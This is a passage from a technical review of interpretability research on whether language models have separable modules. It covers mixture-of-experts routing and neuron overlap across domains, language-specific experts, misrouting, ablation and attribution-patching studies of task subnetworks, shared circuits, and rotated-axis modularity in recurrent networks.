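| Passages with the largest contributions (Herbst and colleagues' method) | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Predictive features | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The labels from Herbst and colleagues' method did much worse in Lasy and colleagues' test than in the original one, and 19% of the labels for OLMoE were so narrow that they scored zero. Herbst and colleagues took their positive examples from passages where the expert was highly active, while Lasy and colleagues drew theirs from everything the router sent to the expert. An expert may do one narrow job when it contributes most but do other things on most of its input. For deciding which experts a domain can do without, the full range of an expert's input matters more than the passages where it is most active.

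### The same tokens in different domains

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked at the neurons inside the experts. They scored each neuron's importance for a collection of text by

importance = ‖v‖ × √( sum over tokens of (p × a)² )

where a is the neuron's activation, v its output weights, and p the share that the router gives to its expert, which is zero when the router skips the expert. A neuron gets a high score if it writes large vectors to the residual stream on many tokens.

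The researchers used nine groups of text: one of code, and two each of chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese, in free-form and multiple-choice formats. They split each group into two halves of 64 documents and took the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer for each half. In six models, the two halves of a group shared 58% to 74% of their top neurons, while different groups shared 15% to 24%. Random sets would share 6.25%.

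This neuron-level result looks very different from the standing committee. OLMoE's neuron overlap of 23.68% between groups corresponds to a Jaccard overlap of about 0.13, compared with 0.87 for its top experts. Measuring neurons rather than experts is not the only reason for the gap, because the studies also used different texts, and Zhou and colleagues recorded every token instead of only the last.

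The groups differ in format as well as subject. When Zhou and colleagues compared free-form and multiple-choice text on the same subject, the overlap was 35%, averaged over several cutoffs. Averaged similarly, it was about 64% for halves of the same group and 17% for all pairs of groups. The drop in overlap from changing only the format (and the datasets that come with it) is therefore more than half the drop from switching to another group. Some neurons that look medical probably specialize in medical exam questions.

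Part of the difference between groups could come from routing alone. If medicine and code use different experts, they will have different top neurons even if the neurons within each expert keep the same order of importance for every group. With a fixed order, if an expert had 100 top neurons for medicine and 80 for code, all 80 would be among the 100. For OLMoE, a fixed order would give an overlap of 39.9% between groups, well above the actual 23.7%. So groups tend to rely on different neurons within the same expert.

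Sampling noise explains some of that shortfall, because even two halves of one group don't share all their neurons. Multiplying the 39.9% by the overlap between halves roughly corrects for this and gives about 30% for OLMoE. For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the same correction gives 20.6%, compared with an actual 19.5%, so routing could account for most of the difference in that model.

In the most useful test, Zhou and colleagues held the tokens fixed by recalculating the importance scores using only token types that occurred in both halves of all nine groups. Only 6 to 11 types met this condition, depending on the model. These are probably punctuation marks, digits and line breaks, because the groups include both Chinese and code.

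| Model | Same group, all tokens | Different groups, all tokens | Same group, shared tokens | Different groups, shared tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 74.3% | 23.7% | 85.7% | 48.2% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 57.8% | 15.2% | 73.6% | 36.3% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 69.7% | 18.7% | 75.0% | 33.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66.1% | 16.3% | 71.7% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66.2% | 19.5% | 72.7% | 30.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66.4% | 19.3% | 72.8% | 30.1% |

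In OLMoE, the overlap between different groups rose from 23.68% to 48.24%. Vocabulary therefore explains a good part of what looked like domain specialization, but not all of it. If it explained everything, a comma would use the same neurons in a medical text as in a program, and the overlap between groups would have risen to about the 85.66% found within groups. Most of the gap between the two overlaps remains in every model, from 74% in OLMoE to 91% in Qwen3.6.

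The result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that each expert specializes in one domain. If the router sent medical text to medical experts and code to code experts, a comma in medical text would go to different experts than a comma in code, and holding the vocabulary fixed would not double the overlap. Specialization by domain also doesn't explain why the experts that contain a domain's neurons process so much text from other domains.

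The test controls for which tokens occur but not for how often they occur. Code has many more line breaks than medical questions do, so neurons that respond to line breaks would rank higher for code. This could produce some of the remaining gap even if context had no effect. With only eight token types in OLMoE, one or two very common ones could have a large influence. Comparing one token type at a time would solve this problem.

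### Experts for languages

Whole experts are most likely to match a domain when that domain is a language, because each language has its own words and often its own script. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, measured how often Qwen3-30B-A3B uses each expert for tokens of each language. The model tended to use the same experts for related languages. For any two languages, its use of experts was more similar in the middle layers than in the early and late ones.

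Chen and colleagues called an expert exclusive to a language if that language accounted for more than a set share of the expert's use. Exclusive experts were common in the early and late layers and rare in between. English and Chinese, which dominate the training data, had the most. Swahili and Bengali had more than German, Spanish or French. Chen and colleagues infer that languages with more training data benefit from sharing experts, but the definition of exclusivity may also contribute to this result. If an expert handled European languages in general, its use would be split among German, Spanish and French, so it would not count as exclusive to any of them, whereas Swahili has no close relative in the sample.

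They then stopped the router from choosing a language's exclusive experts and gave the model mathematics problems in eight languages. The table shows averages over the languages, with each language tested without its own exclusive experts.

| Layers where the experts were blocked | Correct answers | Answers in the right language |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 90.9% |
| Early | 73.1% | 92.0% |
| Middle | 83.6% | 90.6% |
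| Late | 78.4% | 56.9% |

Blocking the early Swahili experts made the model misread the problems. Accuracy in Swahili fell from 54.8% to 6.8%, while the average for the other seven languages fell by only 1.6 points. Blocking the early Bengali experts lowered accuracy by 31.2 points in Bengali and 2.7 points in the other languages. Blocking the early experts for languages with more training data lowered accuracy in those languages much less, and accuracy in French rose slightly.

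When Chen and colleagues blocked a language's late experts, the model often answered in the wrong language. Blocking the French ones reduced the share of answers in French from 88.0% to 3.6%, and blocking the German ones reduced the share in German from 86.0% to 12.4%. When they blocked the late experts of other languages instead, French and German both stayed within 0.2 points of their original scores on average. This is close to a double dissociation between French and German output, and it is stronger causal evidence than in any of the studies of subject domains above.

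The late experts still have a narrow function, which is to control the language of the answer. They do not contain the ability to solve the problem, since accuracy on French questions rose from 86.4% to 88.0% even as the model stopped answering in French. The middle layers, where languages share experts, evidently do much of the problem solving. Removing the French experts would therefore leave the model able to solve questions in French, though keeping only those experts would not preserve that ability.

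### Whether the chosen experts are the best ones

All these studies treat the router's choices as a guide to what the experts can do. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, tested this by trying other choices. They had models solve mathematics problems and kept only correct solutions. For each token of a solution, they took the 32 experts with the highest router scores, added random noise to the scores and chose the new top k, where k is the number of experts the model normally uses. They did this 32 times to get 32 alternative routes. They then ran the rest of the model with each route and recorded the probability the model gave to the next token of the solution.

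They sorted tokens into confident (above 90%), ambiguous (50% to 90%) and fragile (50% or less) groups, based on the average probability under the alternative routes. The table shows results for the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| | Confident | Ambiguous | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Router's choice was the best of the 33 routes | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
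| Probability with the router's choice | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
| Probability with the best route | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |

On fragile tokens, the best route raised the probability by 20.4 percentage points. The increase was smaller in earlier layers (11.4 points in the first and 12.8 in the middle). In the last layer, it was 11.8 points for gpt-oss-20b, 20.8 for OLMoE and 24.9 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Yoon and colleagues trace the problem to the training loss, which depends only on the experts that the router chose. The router therefore never gets direct feedback on whether other experts would have done better with the same token.

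The size of the gap is somewhat misleading, because the best of 33 routes will beat a typical one even if the differences between them are due to chance. Yoon and colleagues also picked the best route after seeing the next token. A solution can often continue in several valid ways, such as with "so" or "thus", and a route that favours the word that happened to come next isn't necessarily better at mathematics.

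On fragile tokens in Qwen3's last layer, the router's choice was the best of 33 routes 0.8% of the time and in the top ten 36.7% of the time. A random choice would be best 3.0% of the time and in the top ten 30.3%. The router's choice was therefore usually a middling route, which makes sense because the other routes are random variations on it. On these tokens, the router's preferences are a poor guide to which experts would predict the next token best.

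Other experiments suggest that some of the missed improvement is real. Yoon and colleagues shifted Qwen3's and gpt-oss-20b's results on competition mathematics by retraining only the last layer's router, which makes up less than 0.001% of the parameters. Chen and colleagues raised the router scores of shared middle-layer experts in Qwen3, with a larger boost for those more strongly associated with English. Accuracy on mathematics problems in Swahili rose from 52.8% to 60.0%, which is a gain of nine questions if the test had 125, as the scores imply. The average gain over six languages was 1.9 points.

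For a partition, this means that a domain's most-used experts may not be the best at handling it, and other experts may be able to replace them. Routing records alone can't show what a model would lose without a particular expert.

### The expert or the neuron

Whole experts are a reasonable unit for language, at least in the early and late layers of Qwen3, but for subjects such as medicine or mathematics, the neurons inside the experts are a better unit. In OLMoE, the seven experts with the most top neurons (those that contribute most) for a group of text hold 64% of those neurons. Keeping only these seven of the 64 experts in each layer would therefore remove more than a third of the top neurons and retain many that the subject hardly uses.

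Herbst and colleagues provide further evidence for looking inside experts. They trained simple classifiers to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of code, from the activity of a few neurons. A single neuron was often nearly enough to detect a concept in MoE models but not in dense ones. However, they reported the best result from any layer of a dense model and from any expert in any layer of an MoE model. OLMoE has 1,024 experts across 16 layers, so its best result was chosen from many more candidates than a dense model's.

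Neurons do not divide cleanly by subject either. Zhou and colleagues found that only 28% to 40% of a group's top neurons, depending on the model, were top neurons for that group alone. Of all the neurons in the experts, just 10% to 24% were at least twice as important for one group as for any other, and 75% to 85% of these favoured the same group on new documents. The 10% to 24% share would be somewhat higher if medicine in two formats counted as one group, since a neuron that serves both formats equally has no clear favourite. Even so, assigning every neuron to one subject would probably be arbitrary for most of them.

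The importance score also measures how much a neuron writes, not how much the prediction depends on it, and Shilov and colleagues' results suggest that this difference can matter a lot. Zhou and colleagues report that their models do rely on a domain's top neurons, but for a partition to be usable, the models must also perform well on other domains without those neurons.

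## Ablation tests of task- and domain-specific subnetworks

Researchers test whether a dense model has separate parts for different tasks by finding the weights or neurons it relies on for one task, disabling them, and measuring the effect on that task and others. Nothing in a dense model marks the boundaries of such a subnetwork, so the result depends heavily on the method used to find it.

### Three ways to find a subnetwork

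The most flexible method learns a mask over individual weights. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, froze the weights of trained networks and gave each weight a number l, which sets the probability of keeping that weight to 1/(1 + e^(−l)). The probabilities start at 0.9. At each training step, the method samples masks from these probabilities, multiplies each weight by 1 to keep it or 0 to remove it, and adjusts the l values to improve performance on one chosen task. A penalty proportional to the sum of the l values lowers the probabilities, so a weight tends to be kept only if the task requires it. The final mask keeps every weight whose probability is above 0.5.

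A good score with the mask applied is weak evidence by itself, since random networks also contain subnetworks that score well. Csordás and colleagues therefore also inverted their masks, deleting the weights each mask had kept. If this destroys the skill and leaves others intact, the original network used those weights only for that skill.

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, remove whole neurons instead. Their selective pruning first deletes the neurons that are most important for a target skill relative to their importance for the network's overall performance. With a simple ratio, a neuron with an importance of 4 for code and 1 for other text would be deleted before a neuron with 10 for both. This spares the neurons that every task needs, which a ranking by importance for code alone would delete first. The method is meant to make a model forget a skill, but the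 same ranking could identify a module. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) objects that the effect of such pruning on a model's overall capabilities remains unknown. The ranking can protect only the abilities that the comparison text exercises.

Attribution patching estimates what each neuron contributes without training a mask or deleting anything. It uses pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different answers, such as "The keys on the table", which calls for "are", and "The key on the table", which calls for "is". Each neuron gets the score

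score of neuron i = (aᵢ on the original prompt − aᵢ on the alternative prompt) × ∂m/∂aᵢ

where aᵢ is the neuron's activation and m measures how strongly the model prefers the original prompt's answer to the alternative's. If the activation is 3 on the original and 1 on the alternative, and m rises by 0.4 per unit of activation, the score is 0.8. This approximates how much m would fall if one ran the original prompt but gave the neuron its activation from the alternative.

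The approximation assumes that the slope stays the same between the two activations. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, applied the method to connections between components and described the basic version as often inaccurate. They averaged the slope over several points between the two prompts, but even this version is better at ranking connections than at measuring the size of their effects. The approximation is faster than testing neurons one at a time. It scores every neuron with two forward passes and one backward pass, while individual tests would take about 2.5 million runs per prompt in a model with 123 billion parameters.

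Shilov and colleagues' score, activation × gradient, is the same estimate with zero as the replacement value. Using activations from a second prompt as the replacement values changes which neurons score highly. A neuron with the same activation on both prompts scores zero, even if the model could not answer without it. Attribution patching therefore finds the neurons that contribute to the difference between the two answers and misses many of those the model uses for both prompts.

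### Separate weights for the same skill

Csordás and colleagues trained small networks to add two pairs of numbers, a + b and c + d, modulo 100. Each pair had its own inputs and outputs, and the networks mostly used different internal weights for the two sums, though they could have shared them. In a feed-forward network, keeping only the weights in the mask learned for the first pair gave 100% accuracy on that pair and 1% on the second, the same as guessing. Deleting those weights instead reduced accuracy on the first pair to 20% but left it at 94% on the second. The results were almost the same with the pairs reversed, and the separation was even clearer in a recurrent network.

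This is close to a double dissociation between two copies of one skill. A double dissociation therefore shows that two sets of weights are separable, but not that the network divides its work by type of computation. When the same networks added or multiplied using shared inputs and outputs, the two operations shared more weights in the first and last layers and fewer in between. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where information enters and leaves the network than on whether the tasks are alike. They suggest that ordinary networks don't easily learn to route data from different places to a common module.

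The masks also depended on the examples used to find them. For problems such as differentiation and solving equations, masks learned on easy examples removed weights that the network needed for hard examples of the same type. A "calculus module" found with simple exercises would therefore be incomplete. These were small networks from 2020, and most lacked attention, which transformers use to move information.

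### Four domains in six large models

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, asked whether large models have distinct neurons for abilities that rely on distinct networks in the human brain. They assembled 46 tasks in four domains:

- Language has eight tasks, mostly on grammar, such as choosing the form of a verb that fits its subject.
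- Formal reasoning has 20 tasks, of which nine cover arithmetic, four logic, and seven code and simple algorithms.
- Physical reasoning has nine tasks, such as predicting whether an object will float.
- Social reasoning has nine tasks, such as inferring how someone feels after losing a competition.

The six models came from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families and had 24 to 123 billion parameters. Han and colleagues used a task with a model only if the model answered both prompts correctly in at least 60% of the pairs, where guessing would give 25%. They applied attribution patching to the feed-forward neurons at the last token before the answer and kept the top 0.1% for each task, which was 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

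The average Jaccard overlap between two tasks' top neurons was 12.9% within a domain and 3.0% across domains. To check that these neurons matter, Han and colleagues took the top neurons for one task and, while the model worked on another, replaced each neuron's activation with its value on the second task's alternative prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points if the two tasks belonged to the same domain and 2.5 points if they didn't. This comparison is stricter than one with random neurons because every set contains neurons that are important for some task.

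| | Formal | Language | Physical | Social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap within the domain | 14.2% | 9.9% | 12.7% | 8.6% |
| Overlap with other domains | 3.1% | 1.0% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| Points lost on the domain's other tasks when its neurons are disturbed | 32.0 | 20.4 | 16.0 | 7.9 |
| Points lost on other domains' tasks when its neurons are disturbed | 3.0 | 0.5 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Points lost on the domain's tasks when other domains' neurons are disturbed | 1.9 | 0.4 | 4.2 | 3.7 |

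Language shows the clearest double dissociation so far in a large dense model. Disturbing the language neurons hardly affects the other domains, and disturbing the other domains' neurons hardly affects language. The evidence for a social module is much weaker. Disturbing the neurons for one social task lowers accuracy on other social tasks by 7.9 points, compared with 3.7 points for neurons from other domains, and neither social ablation comparison is statistically significant.

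The overall figure of 25.9 points mostly reflects formal reasoning, whose 20 tasks account for 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs of source and target tasks. Weighting the four domains equally gives an average of 19.1 points.

The pattern holds in every model, although its strength varies. Overlap within domains is 3.5 times the overlap across domains in Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.1-70B, and 5.9 times in OLMo-2-32B. Ablation lowers accuracy by 18 to 26 points within domains and by 2 to 4 points across them. The pairs of tasks that overlap most are largely the same across models.

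### Distinct but not disjoint

The reported overlaps are plain Jaccard values, so they are directly comparable with chance, which is about 0.05% for sets of this size. The 3.0% overlap across domains is about 60 times that. This means that two tasks from different domains share roughly 6% of their top neurons, compared with 23% for two tasks from the same domain and 0.1% for two random sets. The chance value is somewhat too low because the top neurons for all four domains are concentrated in the middle and late layers, but this could not account for a factor of 60.

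Han and colleagues repeated the analysis with larger and smaller sets. In the table, the overlaps are averages over the six models, and the chance values follow from the set sizes. The accuracy losses are for Qwen2.5-32B, with the four domains weighted equally.

| Neurons kept per task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Chance overlap | Points lost within domains | Points lost across domains |
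|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

The separation between domains fades as the sets of neurons grow. At 5%, two tasks from different domains share about 19% of their neurons, compared with 25% for two tasks from the same domain. Disturbing 5% of the neurons lowers accuracy in other domains by 16.6 points, so a set of that size would make a poor removable module. Overlap rises automatically as sets get larger, as Han and colleagues point out, but the overlap across domains at 5% is still about four times what chance would produce, and the accuracy losses show that the additional neurons matter for other domains.

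The larger sets are more relevant to partitioning the model. Even if no two of the 46 tasks shared any neurons, their top 0.1% sets would cover only 4.6% of the model, leaving the remaining 95% unassigned. Han and colleagues also didn't test whether one domain's neurons are sufficient without the others.

### Misleading a neuron or removing it

Han and colleagues acknowledge that replacing activations with those from an alternative prompt pushes the model towards the wrong answer. The method also misses any neuron that has the same activation on both versions of a task, because the replacement changes nothing, however much the task depends on that neuron. Domains could therefore share neurons despite the small losses across domains.

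Setting activations to zero avoids this problem, and Han and colleagues did so in Qwen2.5-32B. The table gives the points of accuracy lost.

| Domain whose neurons were disturbed | Replaced, same domain | Replaced, other domains | Set to zero, same domain | Set to zero, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 0.4 | 8.5 | 0.7 |
| Formal | 32.9 | 2.7 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| Physical | 14.9 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
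| Social | 5.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

Losses in other domains stay below one point, so the blind spot alone does not explain the small losses. But losses within domains are also much smaller. Silencing the neurons that matter most for one formal task lowers performance on the other formal tasks by 6.2 points, rather than 32.9. The model can evidently do most of its formal reasoning without these neurons, so they are more like carriers of a particular answer than a mathematics module. This may be partly because each set contains only about 1,800 of the model's 1.8 million neurons.

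Han and colleagues illustrate the effect of silencing more neurons with a single question about how heat ages a rubber band. When they set the top 5% of language neurons to zero, Qwen2.5-32B explained the physics correctly but made grammatical errors. With the top 5% of physical-reasoning neurons set to zero instead, its sentences were grammatical but its conclusions were wrong. One answer per condition is too few to measure the effect, but repeating the test over many questions would be a good way to find out whether larger modules are separable.

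### Are the groups really domains?

Han and colleagues assigned the tasks to domains before looking at any neurons. They note that researchers have not tested many of these tasks on human brains, so the assignments are partly hypotheses. As a check, they clustered the tasks by neuron overlap and compared the clusters with the four domains. Agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement. But they set the algorithm to produce four clusters, so the result doesn't show that the tasks naturally fall into four groups.

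Some of the tasks are also near variants of each other. Eight of the nine arithmetic tasks combine addition or multiplication, two or three numbers, and digits or words. Three of the eight language tasks test whether a noun agrees with "this" or "these". Such tasks would be expected to share neurons. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (2025) reports in its title that even distinct kinds of agreement do so. Han and colleagues say that mathematics and code also share more neurons than tasks from different domains do, which is better evidence for a general formal-reasoning group. Averages that leave out near variants would show how strong that group is.

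Prompt format could also matter, as it did in Zhou and colleagues' study of MoE models. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two solved examples followed by a one-word answer.

Answers may be an even bigger confound. Han and colleagues scored neurons at the last token before the answer, and some late neurons promote particular words. Arithmetic answers and many code answers are numbers, social answers often name emotions, and physical answers are words like "floats" and "sinks". Two domains could use different neurons because they need different answer words, even if the reasoning took place in the same neurons. Giving every domain yes-or-no questions would remove this difference, but *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) warns that when two tasks both end in yes or no, a shared effect may come from how the model produces the answer. Comparing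 several answer formats within each domain would help separate the effects of the domain from those of the answer.

To control for the meaning of the prompts, Han and colleagues measured how similar the tasks' prompts were in four ways, ranging from shared words to sentence embeddings, which are vectors that represent a sentence's meaning. Clustering the tasks by these measures reached an agreement of at most 0.39 with the four domains, much lower than clustering by neuron overlap. Belonging to the same domain still predicted higher neuron overlap after they accounted for each measure, but the coefficient was only 0.14 with sentence embeddings, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 for the other three. Much of the domain effect is therefore associated with similarity in meaning. They also controlled only for similarity between the prompts, not between the answers.

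### The GPT-2 comparison

A model that can't do the tasks provides another check on whether the groups come from the texts alone. Han and colleagues used GPT-2 small, which got both prompts right in 77% of the language pairs but only 3% of the formal, 5% of the physical and 9% of the social ones. In those three categories, it usually preferred the same answer for both prompts, so it scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

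The paper says that the modular organization did not emerge in GPT-2, but the results in its supplement are more mixed. Tasks in the same domain still overlapped 2.67 times as much as tasks in different domains, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.0003). The difference was 0.37 standard deviations, compared with at least 0.68 in each of the large models. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.57 and the difference to 0.17 standard deviations. So GPT-2 mainly separates language, the only domain it can handle, from everything else.

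This fits the idea that domain-specific neurons develop only when a model learns to do the tasks. But GPT-2 also differs from the other models in size, age and training, and its top 0.1% contains only 37 neurons per task. Two tasks that share one neuron would have an overlap of 1.4%, so the estimates are noisy. A large model with random weights would be a cleaner baseline. Comparing tasks that the same large model can and can't solve would show whether the specialization depends on ability.

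### Is there a language network?

Hanna and colleagues found less clear-cut results when they looked for parts that are sufficient as well as necessary. They compared five "formal" tasks, which test grammar and word meaning, with five "functional" tasks, which use language to reason or recall facts. The formal tasks included verb agreement and plurals of made-up words, and the functional tasks included naming a country's capital. This use of "formal" differs from Han and colleagues' "formal reasoning". The five models tested had 2 to 8 billion parameters.

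For each task, they searched for a circuit, which is a small set of connections between attention heads, feed-forward layers, the input and the output. They ranked the connections with the improved form of attribution patching and kept as few as possible while preserving at least 85% of the model's performance, measured as

faithfulness = (circuit's score − corrupted model's score) / (full model's score − corrupted model's score)

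The corrupted model receives only the alternative prompt. Connections outside the circuit also carry activations from the alternative prompt, so the circuit must produce the right answer despite misleading signals from the rest of the model.

The circuits averaged 0.7% to 3% of all connections for the tasks with reported figures. The median Jaccard overlap was 15% between two formal tasks and 11% between a formal and a functional one, which gives little support for a single language network. The ratio of these overlaps, about 1.4, happens to match what Han and colleagues found with the top 5% of neurons. A circuit sufficient for a task must include components shared with other tasks, which the top 0.1% of neurons largely leaves out, so the two studies disagree less than their titles suggest.

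Every circuit in every model included all the feed-forward layers. Hanna and colleagues treated each layer as a single component in this analysis, so a layer could still contain separate groups of neurons for different tasks. Circuits made of whole heads and layers needed about a quarter of the model on average. Circuits made of individual entries in each component's output vector were closer in size to a quarter of the model than to 3%. Hanna and colleagues call these entries neurons, although they are not feed-forward neurons in the usual sense.

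Hanna and colleagues then ran each circuit on the other tasks. A formal task's circuit recovered a median of 11% of the performance on another formal task, and a functional task's circuit recovered 14% on another functional task. Between the two kinds, the medians were 1% and 5%. Clustering the tasks by these results separated formal from functional tasks, but even within each group, recovery was too low for one circuit to replace another.

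AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, adapted a method from brain imaging. They showed models 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, then picked the units that responded more to the sentences. These units are coordinates of the residual stream after each layer, not feed-forward neurons. Setting the top 1% to zero severely impaired all ten models they tested. For example, Mistral-7B normally continues "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". It repeated "fool" over and over without the language units, but still gave the normal continuation after losing the same number of random units.

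Hanna and colleagues dispute the conclusion that these units form a language network. A few coordinates in a transformer have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and damaging them ruins the whole model. A method that looks for large differences in activation is likely to pick these coordinates, whatever they do, while a random sample will mostly miss them. Random units with similarly large activations would be a fairer control. A model that can only produce gibberish probably can't solve written mathematics problems either, so the experiment doesn't show that the damage is specific to language.

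The same approach gave mixed results for other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues found specialized units for reasoning in three of the ten models and for social inference in four. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) then tested 11 language models and five vision-language models with 3 to 90 billion parameters. Removing the 1% of units that responded most to a domain did not hurt performance significantly more than removing random units or the least active ones. On a mathematics test, removing the least active units hurt performance most. Removing units picked for mathematics also hurt social reasoning more than removing units picked for social reasoning did.

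These negative results don't rule out separate neurons for mathematics and social reasoning, because Jamaa and colleagues used only ten stories of each kind to find the social units and looked at coordinates of the residual stream. The results do show that a unit's response to a domain is a poor predictor of whether ablating the unit will hurt performance in that domain, which agrees with Shilov and colleagues' comparison of activity and influence. Han and colleagues chose neurons by influence and got much better separation between domains, although social reasoning was their weakest domain too.

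### Parts for individual languages

In *Examining Modularity in Multilingual LMs via Language-Specialized Subnetworks*, Choenni, Shutova and Garrette (2023) looked for subnetworks of attention heads in XLM-R, a multilingual model. They fine-tuned it on examples in five languages and then, for each language, repeatedly removed the 10% of heads that mattered least, stopping when performance dropped to 95% of the original.

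One study measured specialization by identifying which training examples had helped the model most with each test question. An example counted as helpful if training on it would change the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the test question. For German product reviews, 33% of the 100 most helpful examples were German with the full model and 35% with the German subnetwork. The share of English examples rose more, from 17% to 24%. Across languages and tasks, using a language's own subnetwork usually raised that language's share by one to eight percentage points.

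The specialization is real but slight. On the paraphrase task, random subnetworks of heads did not raise the German share, so the choice of heads matters. But on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the German and Russian subnetworks shared all their heads with the English one, so disabling the English heads would disable theirs too. Choenni and colleagues measured where the model's knowledge came from, not what it would lose if heads were disabled, so the comparison with ablation studies is indirect.

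The subnetworks may overlap because many languages need some of the same weights. Hanna and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Zhang and others that found a "core linguistic region" of parameters whose removal harms a model in many languages. They add that Zhang and others did not check whether the damage was limited to language. The experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B that control the answer's language are still better evidence for language-specific parts.

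### Circuits that several tasks share

Transformers sometimes reuse the same components for tasks that look different. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compared two tasks in GPT-2 medium. In the first, the model finishes a sentence like "Alice and Bob went to the store. Then Alice gave a bottle of water to", where the answer is "Bob". In the second, it reads a list of coloured objects and gives the colour of one of them. The circuits for the two tasks shared about 78% of their attention heads and worked in largely the same way. Both tasks require the model to pick one item from several in the text and copy it.

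Hanna and colleagues found a weaker form of the same relationship in newer models. The circuits for these two tasks and a third, identifying what is in a particular box, had an average Jaccard overlap of 27%, compared with a median of 11% for all pairs of tasks. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* describes a 2024 study by Nainani and others in which the circuit for the task about names carried over to differently worded prompts, with some additional connections. It also cautions against assuming that a circuit will or won't be reused in a new setting.

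The reuse of circuits across tasks helps researchers understand a model, because an account of one circuit can explain several behaviours, but it also makes the model harder to divide by subject. Attention heads that copy an item from a list are as useful for contracts as for computer programs, so they would have to belong to every domain's subnetwork or to a common core that always runs.

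## Separable functions that share the same neurons

Han and colleagues found fairly distinct neurons for language and formal reasoning, but many searches for specialized neurons fail. Saha and colleagues argue that these failures don't rule out modular computation, because two functions can use all the same neurons and still depend on different combinations of their activations.

### Functions on rotated axes

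In the a-and-b network from the first section, the neurons r and s give a code score of r + s and a French score of r − s. If r is 4 and s is 2 on some text, the code score is 6 and the French score is 2.

| Intervention | r | s | Code score | French score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Delete neuron r | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Delete neuron s | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Remove the direction (1, 1) | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
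| Remove the direction (1, −1) | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

Deleting either neuron changes both scores, but removing a direction erases one score and leaves the other unchanged. Here, removing a direction means either subtracting the neurons' average from both or setting both to that average.

Saha and colleagues search for such directions with a matrix Q, which has nothing to do with the modularity score Q. It turns a layer's vector of activations, h, into a new vector with three blocks:

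z = Qh = [z_A, z_B, z_res]

The first two blocks should carry functions A and B. A layer always represents more than two functions, so the residual block holds everything else. To ablate function A, one sets z_A to zero and multiplies by the inverse of Q to return to the original neurons.

There are three levels of modularity, depending on which matrices are allowed:

- At the unit level, Q is a permutation, which only reorders the neurons. It works if the two functions use separate neurons.
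- At the orthogonal level, Q can rotate or reflect the space but must preserve lengths and angles. The example above needs a matrix of this kind.
- At the linear level, Q can be any invertible matrix with a bounded condition number, which is the ratio between the most and the least that it stretches any direction.

The linear level covers functions whose directions are not at right angles. If the code score were r and the French score were r + s, no rotation would fully separate them, but the linear change of coordinates z = (r, r + s) would. Setting the first entry of z to zero and keeping the second changes the activations (4, 2) to (0, 6), so the code score drops from 4 to 0 and the French score stays at 6. Each level includes the previous one, so the strictest level that works shows how the network arranges the two functions.

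### Ablation in recurrent networks

Saha and colleagues tested the idea most thoroughly on recurrent networks with 256 units, trained on tasks from neuroscience. They learned Q together with two linear readouts, one predicting task A's correct outputs from z_A and the other predicting task B's from z_B. They then ablated each block at every time step and measured accuracy on new trials. Their dissociation index is

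the smaller drop on the intended tasks − the larger drop on the other tasks

with negative values set to zero. In one experiment, networks judged either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, with about 87% accuracy on both. Ablating the motion block lowered accuracy by 36.4 points on motion and 3.6 on colour. Ablating the colour block lowered it by 31.4 points on colour and 2.6 on motion. The index is therefore 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. That is a strong result, because guessing gives 50% on these two-way choices and the index could not have gone much above 0.37.

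The other main experiment used networks trained on 11 tasks. Saha and colleagues compared two tasks that have little in common: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. Some networks used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, and others used tanh, which limits activations to between −1 and 1.

| Tasks | Activation function | Unit | Orthogonal | Linear |
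|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite direction and stronger stimulus | Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Opposite direction and stronger stimulus | tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Motion and colour | tanh | about 0 | about 0 | 0.28 |

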